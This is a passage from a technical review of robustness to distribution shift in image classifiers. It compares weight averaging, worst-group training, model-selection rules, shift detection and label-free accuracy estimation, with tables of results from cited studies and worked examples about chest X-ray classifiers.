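Some pretrained models can classify images before any fine-tuning. CLIP, for example, learned from images and their captions, and it can label a photograph by finding which of several captions, such as "a photo of a lemon", fits it best. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

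new weights = (1 − α) · original weights + α · fine-tuned weights.

With α = 0.5, the averaged model beat both of the models it came from.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the original and the fully fine-tuned model | 86.8% | 76.9% |

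The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose that on an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model puts the correct class ahead by 3 points, while the original puts a wrong class ahead by 1. The average puts the correct class ahead by 1. On a sketch, the original may favor the correct class by more than the fine-tuned model favors a wrong one. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern, with the fine-tuned model more confident on ImageNet and the original more confident on shifted images.

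There is no such guarantee when all layers change. Averaging two networks trained from different random starts usually gives a useless model. Averaging the original and fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning begins at the original weights and seems to stay in a region where the models in between are also accurate.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging improved accuracy on shifted data by 1.7 to 23.2 points across six further shifts and lowered accuracy on in-domain data by at most 0.3 points. This held even for satellite and wildlife images, where the original model was right less than 30% of the time. The evidence covers only image classification, and the method needs an original model that can already attempt the task.

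### Learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, increasing it from a very small to a moderate value during fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 8 on the shifted sets. Two moderate settings differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 on the shifted sets. Giving up the 0.3 points for more robustness would be worthwhile if the chance of the shift were above about 4%, but a developer who looked only at the ImageNet scores would not see this tradeoff.

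In contrast, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found more recently that large learning rates made networks rely less on shortcuts (*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, 2025). In one test, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The correct label is the dimmer digit, but the brighter one matches the label in 97.5% of training images. Networks trained with a high learning rate were more likely to use the dimmer digit. Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to the few images in which the digits differ. At a high learning rate, the network makes confident mistakes on these images, and those mistakes produce a large loss.

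The two results probably differ because only the pretrained network started with useful features, which large steps can erase. In the digits test, the network still has to learn the stable feature, and large steps seem to keep it from settling on the easier one.

The stable feature in such tests also predicts the training label perfectly, so a network can drop the shortcut without losing in-domain accuracy. For classifiers A and B, the shortcut predicts the label better than the stable feature does in the training domain, so dropping it would lower in-domain accuracy at any learning rate.

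### Training for the worst group

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss on the group where the model does worst. It requires a group label for each training example. If ordinary training selects a model with error rates of 5% in a large group and 40% in a small one, Group DRO would instead select a model with error rates of 15% in both.

Last-layer retraining is an alternative that takes less compute. An ordinary network may have learned the stable feature but still give the shortcut more weight in its last layer. The developer keeps the learned features and retrains only that layer on a smaller set with balanced groups, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

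*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to tell whether retraining the last layer on old data could help. The developer trains a new last layer on the fixed features, using some labelled data from the new domain. If even that layer does badly, the features no longer separate the classes, and retraining on old data will not help. If it does well, the developer still has to check whether one last layer can work for both domains.

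Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own newer method, MARLA, in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. In the results below, the developer knew only one attribute in each dataset, which was race for the chest X-rays and whether a comment mentioned Black people for the online comments. The worst-performing group could be one the developer had not listed.

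| Method | Chest X-rays, average | Chest X-rays, worst group | Comments, average | Comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.6% | 41.7% | 92.3% | 48.0% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% | 69.6% | 89.5% | 66.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 72.3% | 63.9% | 90.6% | 66.5% |
| MARLA | 78.7% | 73.4% | 90.2% | 66.1% |

On the X-rays, Group DRO is 28 points more accurate than ordinary training in the worst group but almost 8 points less accurate on average. If the same group is worst under both methods, ordinary training remains more accurate overall until that group supplies about 22% more of the cases than it does now. The scores are uncertain because each is a mean of three runs, and the worst-group results for Group DRO and last-layer retraining on the X-rays varied by 8 to 11 points. The test data also come from the same collections as the training data, so the scores do not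 measure how the models would perform at another hospital.

Worst-group training can harm a group that the developer didn't list. Suppose one model has errors of 12%, 20% and 15% in three equal groups, and another has 16%, 16% and 30%. Ordinary training would select the first model because its average error is lower. A developer who knew about only the first two groups and used Group DRO would get the second, which lowers the worst known error from 20% to 16% but doubles the error in the third group. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that every set of groups contains at least one whose omission either makes ordinary training just as good for the remaining groups or allows a solution like the second model. They do not claim that omitting a group always harms it.

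### Correcting the cases that the model gets wrong

MARLA does not need group labels for training. It starts from an ordinary model and a held-out set of labelled examples, and proceeds as follows:

1. Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.2 counts about 16 times as much as one with p = 0.9.
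2. The method finds the k directions in the network's features along which the weighted examples vary most.
3. It learns a correction to the model's scores that can use only those directions.

With ten directions and two classes, the correction has only 20 adjustable numbers. This restriction matters, because the same weighting with an unrestricted last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of only 56.4% on the chest X-rays, compared with 75.3% for MARLA, when neither method had group information.

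In that setting, MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. Its effect on average accuracy varied. On photographs of celebrities, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8% and kept the average at about 95%, but on the chest X-rays the average fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

The method cannot add a feature the network never learned. It also gives the most weight to examples whose recorded label looks improbable, and some of those labels will be wrong, so a developer with noisy labels should check a sample of the heavily weighted examples first.

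Other recent methods give more weight to cases where a shortcut fails. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied models that judge which of two answers about an image is better. These models often ignored the image and relied on patterns in the text. Li, Wen and colleagues trained a second model on the text alone and gave more weight to the examples it got wrong. Average accuracy on new datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

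In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images, using many pictures with misleading cues, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. Accuracy on kinds of cue absent from the training pictures rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but overall performance fell by 14%. If that means 14 percentage points, the fine-tuned model is the better choice only when more than about a quarter of the questions involve misleading pictures. The test of new cues had only about 25 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

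### Choosing among trained models

Each of these methods has settings to tune, and the rule for choosing them can matter more than the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives on DomainBed's seven datasets. They tried 20 random settings for every method and used three rules to choose among the results. The table shows average accuracy on the new domains.

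| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Best special method | IRM on ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% | 36.3% |
| Labelled examples from the new domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 70.2% |

Under every rule, the best special method beat ordinary training by less than one point. In 2020, this was strong evidence against earlier claims of much larger gains, which had been measured against poorly tuned baselines. It is weaker evidence about harmful shortcuts, because most of these datasets may not contain one.

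The last column shows why Teney and colleagues object to choosing by in-domain score. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) tries to learn features for which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. On ColoredMNIST, where the colour of a digit is a shortcut, the search produced IRM models that averaged 70.2% on new domains. Choosing by in-domain score instead selected models that averaged 51.8%, because models that use colour do better in training domains where colour helps.

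This also happens with ordinary training on natural images. Accuracy on wildlife photographs from new locations was 47.2% when the researchers chose settings on the old domains and 52.7% when they chose them on the new one. On the other five datasets, the difference was at most 1.4 points. In-domain selection therefore misses much better models on some problems, and a developer cannot tell from the in-domain scores which problems those are.

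Choosing models by their accuracy on a left-out training domain, as a substitute for data from the new one, did worse on average than the ordinary rule. Most of the gap comes from ColoredMNIST. Without it, ordinary training averages 69.5% under the ordinary rule and 68.7% under the left-out-domain rule. A left-out domain is a good guide only if it differs from the others in the way the future data will, and in ColoredMNIST the domains differ in opposite directions.

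Labelled examples from the new domain are the best basis for choosing a model, even if there are few. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models this way, they evaluated each method on these examples only 20 times, once for each hyperparameter setting, and did not use the examples to decide when to stop training. A developer should likewise limit the number of evaluations and keep separate examples for the final test.

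### Signals from the training domain alone

Sometimes no data from the new domain are available. Two recent studies tested whether a metric other than accuracy, computed only on data from the original domain, could identify the more robust model.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted versions of its images. They scored signals for choosing among the networks by regret, where 0 means always choosing the best available network and 1 means always choosing the worst. One signal was *sharpness*, which is how much the training loss rises after a small change to the weights. A version of sharpness had a regret of 0.132, compared with 0.178 for accuracy on held-out images and 0.394 for a random choice. The confidence intervals for sharpness and accuracy overlap, so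 the difference between them may be due to chance.

"Best" here means the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images, not the highest accuracy on corrupted images. A network that falls from 99% to 75% has a larger gap than one that falls from 80% to 65%, but it is more accurate on both sets of images. The two criteria should nearly agree in the main analysis, which includes only networks with an average training loss of 0.01 or less. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so these networks misclassify at most about 1.4% of the training images. But Nakai and colleagues did not fix the 0.01 limit in advance, and they do not recommend using sharpness to find the most accurate network.

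*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* predicts accuracy itself, but for a different task. The researchers took networks for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of pretrained weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. They measured how many dimensions each class of ImageNet images occupies in the network's features, and how efficiently the network separates the classes. More dimensions and higher efficiency suggest that the features are not too narrowly fitted to ImageNet.

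They then trained a new last layer for each of nine other tasks, such as recognising flowers or cars. The two measures identified the better set of weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while ImageNet accuracy did so in only 37% of comparisons across all 20 networks. The measures were inconclusive for six networks, and for the largest network they were right on only one of the nine tasks.

This result is useful for choosing a pretrained network to build on. It is less relevant to a finished classifier at a new hospital. The classes stay the same there, as they did in the corrupted-image test, which in-domain accuracy predicted best. For such a classifier, sharpness or geometry is at most a way to choose between candidates with nearly equal accuracy.

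### When to drop a predictive feature

Another option is to leave out features whose relation to the outcome might change. In theory, features that cause the outcome are the safest to keep. If their relation to the outcome stays the same, what a model learned from them alone still applies, however the other features change.

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models that use only causal features transfer better, using 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health and employment. These models did not transfer better, and they were less accurate in both the old and new domains than models that used every available feature.

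This does not contradict the theory, which is about the worst case. A feature can lose much of its predictive value and still improve predictions. In the earlier regression example, the model that used a noisy copy of the answer predicted better until the noise variance had more than tripled. The shifts in Nastl and Hardt's data may not have been that large. The theory also assumes that the relation between the causes and the outcome stays fixed, which may not hold if the dataset omits some causes.

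The formula for choosing between two models can also be used to decide whether to keep a feature. In the regression example, keeping the extra feature lowers the loss by 0.5 if nothing changes but raises it by 1 if the noise variance goes from 1 to 7. Dropping the feature therefore lowers the expected loss only if the probability of that shift is above one third.

That chance can be high when the feature reflects how clinicians work rather than what is wrong with the patient, as with the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Dropping a feature also loses little accuracy when the remaining features contain most of the same information. But the model may then learn the same shortcut from those features, so the developer should retrain without the dropped feature and test the new model on data from a source not used in training.

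Dropping a feature from an image is harder than dropping one from a table. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest viewing data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, as a way to remove features. If the developer varies the colours at random, for example, colour predicts the label less reliably and the network learns to depend on it less. This helps when colour is a shortcut, but it would do harm where colour is a real sign of disease.

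Forcing features to be alike in every domain is riskier. Galstyan and colleagues found that on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, making the features more alike across hospitals also made them worse at the new hospital. On ColoredMNIST, most methods made the features alike only across the training domains.

### When the conflict disappears

The conflict often comes from how the developer trained the model. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with sketches, training only the last layer gave better results on both old and new data than training every layer, and averaging CLIP's weights improved both scores on ImageNet. A developer should try such methods before weighing how likely the shift is, because a model that does better on both kinds of data is the better choice whether or not the shift happens.

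Correcting the labels or adding a clearer kind of scan can also make the stable feature a better guide than the shortcut, and ordinary training will then favour it. A small labelled set from the new domain may be enough for training as well as for choosing a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label some cartoons.

None of this helps if the shortcut contains information that nothing else provides, as it does for classifiers A and B. The hospital can still avoid choosing one of them permanently. If it could use A until the shift began and then switch to B, its accuracy would be 90% before the shift and 77.5% after.

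In practice, the hospital would switch from A to B some time after the shift. Suppose it needs a classifier for 12 months, any shift would come at the start, and staff would take two months to notice it. After a shift, A followed by B would average 70.4% over the year, 7.1 points less than B alone. Starting with A would then be the better choice unless the chance of a shift was above 64%, compared with 23% if the hospital kept A all year. If staff took six months to notice, the threshold would be 37%.

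## Detecting shift and estimating accuracy without new labels

A hospital that plans to switch from classifier A to classifier B after a shift must first detect the shift. The surest way is to label some new films and count the errors, but a confirmed diagnosis can take weeks, and the bank in Hand's study had to wait two years to learn who had repaid a loan. Unlabelled films arrive every day, and with these alone the hospital can test whether the inputs have changed and try to estimate how much accuracy has fallen as a result. Detecting a change is much easier than estimating its effect, but a detected change may not have reduced accuracy at all.

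### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A *two-sample test* compares a set of old inputs with a set of new ones. It gives the probability that a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both sets came from the same distribution. For a single number, such as the average brightness of a film, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every level z, it compares the share of old films at or below z with the share of new films at or below z, and takes the largest gap:

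D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

Suppose the gap is largest at a brightness where 30% of old films and 55% of new ones fall below it, so D is 0.25. A gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time with 100 films in each set, but more than half the time with 20.

An X-ray has too many pixels for this to work well pixel by pixel, so developers usually reduce each image to a few numbers first. They can use the scores the classifier already produces, or train a *domain classifier* to tell old inputs from new ones and check whether it does better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on. This is the source-guessing test again, with "old" and "new" as the sources.

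The choice of numbers can decide whether the test finds anything. In Li's two-feature model, the classifier follows the shortcut, whose accuracy falls from 90% to 35% when it flips, while the stable feature stays at 77.5%. Yet each feature, taken alone, looks the same as before, because it still has the value +1 in half of the cases. The classifier still calls half of the films abnormal. What changes is how often the two features agree:

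- before the flip, 0.775 × 0.90 + 0.225 × 0.10 = 72%
- after the flip, 0.775 × 0.35 + 0.225 × 0.65 = 41.75%

In 50 new cases, the developer would expect 36 agreements and get about 21, a drop that would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Testing each feature separately or testing the classifier's answers would miss this drop. Testing the classifier's confidence would catch it, because a well-calibrated classifier is more confident when the features agree.

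### How well the tests work on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on images, for which there was no established practice at the time. They simulated ten kinds of shift on handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often some of the tests detected a shift at the 5% significance level, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

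| What the test used | 20 new images | 100 | 500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's scores for every class | 28% | 47% | 65% | 79% |
| Classifier's final answers | 7% | 22% | 40% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | 15% | 36% | 47% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 3% | 21% | 42% | 67% |

The classifier's scores worked best overall for detecting shift, and any classifier that outputs scores can be used this way without further training. The domain classifier did badly with few images, probably because it had to learn from half of them and leave the rest for the test. With the classifier's scores, the test detected large shifts 54% of the time from 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts equally often.

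Some of the detected shifts did no harm. Using a collection of objects photographed from all sides, Rabanser and colleagues took the old images from one half of the camera angles and the new images from the other half. The test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. With enough data, a test will detect differences this trivial, so an alarm by itself is a poor reason to replace a classifier.

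To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. They needed hundreds of times fewer labels than if they had labelled every image. These images may also be the hardest to classify, so low accuracy on them is a warning rather than an estimate of average accuracy.

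### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, usually the probability they give to the chosen class. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the simplest estimate of accuracy on new data is the classifier's *average confidence* on that data. But a classifier that is calibrated in its training domain often isn't after a shift, and neural networks tend to be too confident.

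The *difference of confidences* estimates accuracy on new data by subtracting the drop in average confidence from the known in-domain accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of old films with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence on new films is 85%. Average confidence alone gives an estimate of 85%, while the difference of confidences gives 90 − (95 − 85) = 80%.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested average confidence and the difference of confidences on ImageNet classifiers under several natural shifts. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave estimates that were wrong by 23 percentage points on average. Average confidence reduced this error to 9.2 points, and the difference of confidences reduced it to 7.2. They also fitted a regression on artificially corrupted images to predict the fall in accuracy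 from the fall in confidence, which reduced the error to 5.0 points. But on photographs that other researchers had collected because classifiers mislabel them, the same regression was wrong by 39 points on average.

General measures of the distance between old and new data did worse. One of them, the Fréchet distance, matched the difference of confidences in predicting accuracy on new kinds of artificial corruption, but on natural shifts it was less accurate than plain average confidence. A large change in the inputs may have little effect on the errors, as it did with the photographs from the other half of the circle.

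Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead of an average:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out examples from the training domain.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of those examples falls below.
3. Use the share of new examples below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

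If the classifier is wrong on 10% of old films, the threshold is set at the confidence that 10% of old films fall below, say 0.62. If 27% of new films fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 73%. This estimate is correct if the classifier is also wrong on 27% of new films, even if those aren't exactly the films below the threshold.

The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, after the researchers recalibrated every classifier on old data. "Two runs" means training the classifier twice and estimating its error rate as the share of new examples on which the two resulting models disagree. The threshold column measures confidence by entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all classes.

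| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two runs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images from a later period | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews by other people | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals of species absent from training (Living-17) | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

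The threshold gave the best estimates in all five cases, but its 11-point error on new species is larger than many of the accuracy differences between candidate classifiers.

Garg and colleagues also prove that the threshold can give an exact accuracy estimate when a shortcut weakens. In their model, the stable feature always points to the correct class, if sometimes weakly. The classifier is wrong only when the shortcut points to the other class and the stable feature is too weak to outweigh it. Suppose the shortcut misleads on 10% of old cases and the classifier is wrong on half of those. Its confidence is low only where the features conflict, so the threshold also falls in the middle of that group. If the shortcut misleads on 40% of new cases, the classifier is wrong on 20% of them, and 20% fall below the threshold. The estimate is exact because the stable feature is never wrong and its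 range of strengths stays the same. If its strong values disappear from the new data, the method overestimates accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

One way to compare two classifiers on unlabelled data is to count how often they give the same answer. This method misses the mistakes that both classifiers make because they share a defect, which may be why it failed on the Amazon reviews.

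*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement less directly. It plots the agreement of many pairs of neural networks on new data against their agreement on old data, on probit axes. When the networks' accuracies, plotted the same way, lie close to a rising line, the agreements do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. On the satellite images, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. A developer can therefore draw the agreement line without labels and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data from in-domain accuracy. On the invented line used earlier (slope 0.8, intercept −0.2), 93.3% accuracy on old films gives an estimate of about 84% on new ones.

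A refined version also uses how much each pair agrees on the new data. Write q for the probit of an accuracy or agreement, and a for the slope of the line. For every pair of classifiers,

average q of their new accuracies = q(new agreement) + a · [average q of their old accuracies − q(old agreement)].

Suppose both classifiers score 93.3% on the old data and agree on 90% of it. The line predicts they will agree on about 80% of the new data. If they agree on only 75%, the formula lowers their estimated accuracy from 84% to 80%. With three or more classifiers, the developer can combine the equations for all pairs to estimate each classifier's accuracy separately.

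The average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points on eight shifts where accuracies followed a line. On two where they did not, the Camelyon17 tissue images and wildlife photographs from new cameras, it rose to about 5 points, compared with about 12 for the threshold method. Unlike confidence, the agreement plot can also show, without labels, when in-domain accuracy is a poor guide. On Camelyon17, the line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy.

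This evidence has two gaps. The slopes match only for neural networks, not for methods such as random forests. Baek and colleagues also leave aside cases in which models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse on new data, which is when a developer most needs a warning. They do not prove that agreement would fall along with accuracy in those cases.

### Why the same inputs can mean 35% or 90% accuracy

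In the two-feature model, one can calculate what each method would estimate after the shortcut flips. A classifier calibrated in training has a confidence of 96.9% when the features agree and 72.3% when they disagree. Its average confidence was 90% before the shift, equal to its accuracy. Afterwards it is

0.4175 × 96.9% + 0.5825 × 72.3% = 82.6%.

| Method | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 83% |
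| Difference of confidences | 83% |
| Threshold (splitting ties at random) | 79% |
| Agreement between retrained copies | 100% |
| True accuracy | 35% |

The retrained copies agree on every case because they all follow the shortcut. All four accuracy estimates are far too high. A more cautious formula would not solve the problem, because the same inputs can arise in other ways.

| What changed | How often the features agree | Accuracy of the classifier |
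|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is now right 35% of the time | 41.75% | 35% |
| The stable feature is now right 39.7% of the time | 41.75% | 90% |
| Disagreements are more common, but each combination of features means what it did before | 41.75% | 82.6% |

Each combination of feature values has the same frequency in all three cases, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish them. A method that uses only the inputs must give the same estimate for all three. That estimate will be wrong by at least 27.5 points in one of the first two cases. Average confidence exactly equals the accuracy in the last case, which is covariate shift.

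The choice of classifier depends on the same unknown. Suppose a hospital responds to the alarm by replacing A, which follows the shortcut, with B, which follows the stable feature. It gains 42.5 points if the shortcut has flipped, but loses 50 if the stable feature has broken.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and an assumption about the shift together leave just one possible relation between inputs and labels. Classical bounds on error in a new domain, discussed in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), have the same problem. They include the lowest combined error that any one classifier in a given family could achieve on the old and new data, which generally cannot be estimated without new labels. For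 A and B, this combined error is 45% if the shortcut has flipped (B's error is 22.5% in each domain) and 20% if the stable feature has broken (A's error is 10% in each).

The developer can settle the question by assuming that the stable feature still works and that the errors of the two features are independent. The shortcut's new accuracy s must then satisfy 0.775s + 0.225(1 − s) = 0.4175, so s is 35%. A doctor may have good grounds for the first assumption, because the meaning of a shadow on the lung is unlikely to change overnight, while a new member of staff could easily start marking films differently.

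With further evidence, the developer can rely on a weaker assumption. Suppose a third feature is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent of the other features' errors. If the shortcut has flipped, the third feature agrees with the stable feature on 64% of cases and with the shortcut on 42.5%. If the stable feature has broken, the figures are 45% and 70%. The developer can now see which feature disagrees with the other two, although the inputs would look the same if those two had both reversed instead. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds this kind of outside evidence by including a large general-purpose model in the estimate. That should help if the general model does not rely on the same shortcut.

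### Which estimates rank models correctly

Accuracy estimates that are all ten points too high still let a developer pick the best model. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether ten estimation methods rank models correctly. It measures the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracies across 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets.

Agreement did well most often, with a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, compared with 19 for the confidence threshold and only 5 for the difference of confidences. Neighbourhood invariance and COTT were also among the best four methods. Neighbourhood invariance alters each new image slightly and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. COTT compares the model's predictions on new data with how common each class was in the old data.

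| New data | Threshold | Difference of confidences | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
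| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Ill women (CheXpert chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

Most methods worked on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, but were less reliable on natural shifts. The last three rows are subgroups in which a spurious correlation learned in training leads to errors. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will classify a blond man as not blond with high confidence, so its confidence doesn't reveal the error. On the X-rays of ill women, four of the five methods tended to rank the worse models higher, and the threshold was close to useless.

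Label shift could also explain some of these failures, including COTT's strongly negative correlations, because each of the three subgroups contains only one class. Blond people are a minority in CelebA, so the more blond men a model classifies correctly, the less its predictions match the original class frequencies and the lower COTT's accuracy estimate.

Yu and colleagues ran a partial check on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They predicted accuracy separately for each class, so each test again contained a single class but no strong spurious correlation. Five methods, not including COTT, had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their view that spurious correlations play a key part. The subgroup results come from 30 models per dataset and as few as 180 photographs, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

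### Comparing circuits inside the network

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, by Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs no data from the new domain. It identifies *circuits*, the small sets of neurons and connections that produce a network's prediction for a given class. The premise is that a network is more likely to recognise dogs in sketches if it uses much the same circuit to recognise them in photographs and paintings.

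The researchers extract a circuit for each class in each training domain and measure how similar the circuits are on a scale from 0 to 1. The *circuit alignment score* is

average similarity for the same class across domains − average similarity between different classes.

If two classes have same-class similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 and cross-class similarities of 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A low score can mean that a class's circuit changes between domains or that the circuits of different classes have become similar.

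Across 48 networks on PACS, the circuit alignment score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a left-out domain. Agreement reached 0.72 and the confidence threshold 0.58, even though both used unlabelled images from that domain. In-domain accuracy reached 0.73, and it also slightly outperformed agreement on two other collections. A developer who only wanted to rank the networks would therefore have gained nothing by using agreement or the confidence threshold instead of in-domain accuracy. Unlabelled images were more useful to two other methods, which compare circuits. For vision transformers on PACS, these reached 0.89 and 0.98, against 0.91 for the circuit alignment score. The better of the two also needs validation data that cover the expected kind of shift.

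The practical gain from circuits was smaller than one would expect from the correlations. With cartoons as the new domain, a developer would have found the best network by testing the five with the highest circuit scores, but would have had to test seven if choosing by in-domain accuracy.

The networks also ranged from simple ones to large pretrained ones. Those trained with IRM did best, and those trained ordinarily did worst. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no such gap in their much larger comparison, so the result may depend on this set of networks. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking by circuit score becomes stable as the number of sampled domains grows. They assume that this ranking matches the ranking by accuracy, which they support with experiments but do not prove. With only one training domain, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52.

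The method is also unlikely to detect a shortcut that works in every training domain. If all the training hospitals mark abnormal films the same way, a network that relies on the marking can use one circuit everywhere and get a high score. The researchers recommend using the score alongside ordinary validation to help choose models.

### Flagging single unusual inputs

A two-sample test needs a batch of new films, whereas *outlier detection* scores each film individually and sends the most unusual ones to a person. Papers usually call it out-of-distribution detection, and most of them test it on *semantic shift*, which *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines as the appearance of new classes. For example, a chest X-ray classifier might receive a film of a knee. None of its possible answers would be right, so the best outcome is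 for the detector to flag the film.

Outlier detection would not have helped in the two-feature example. All four combinations of feature values were common in training, with the rarest making up 14% of cases. The shift changes only their proportions, so no single new case is unusual.

Even when a dataset contains outliers, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one film in 100 is an outlier, and a detector flags 80% of outliers and 5% of ordinary films. Out of 10,000 films, it flags 80 outliers and 495 ordinary films, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct.

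Many detectors use the classifier's own confidence or internal features, so how well they work depends on how the developer trained the classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether more accurate classifiers are also better at recognising unfamiliar images. It used 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods, and tested each network with 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images.

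Detection improved with in-domain accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version of the network. Above that, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). An average effect this small would not justify rejecting a more accurate classifier, but detectors differed widely. Some, such as SCALE and ReAct, became clearly worse with the more accurate networks, while others hardly changed.

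The likely cause is the training methods developers use to gain the last few points of accuracy. MixUp, for example, blends pairs of training images and their labels. Such methods narrow the range of the network's scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The detectors SCALE and ReAct rely on activation patterns typical of standard training, and newer training methods alter those patterns. Detectors based on feature distances, or on statistics from many layers, were more stable.

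Another weakness of confidence as an outlier score is that it often fails to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar but difficult ones. Krumpl and colleagues found that confidence separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but the AUROC fell to 0.68 when the familiar images were misclassified. GRAM, a detector based on statistics from many layers, scored 0.90 in both comparisons.

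The main study covers only one architecture, ResNet-50, though a preliminary check on another type of network gave similar results. A developer who switches to a more accurate classifier should therefore retest the outlier detector with it, using some films that the detector ought to reject.

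## Monitoring a deployed classifier and tracing the cause of a fall

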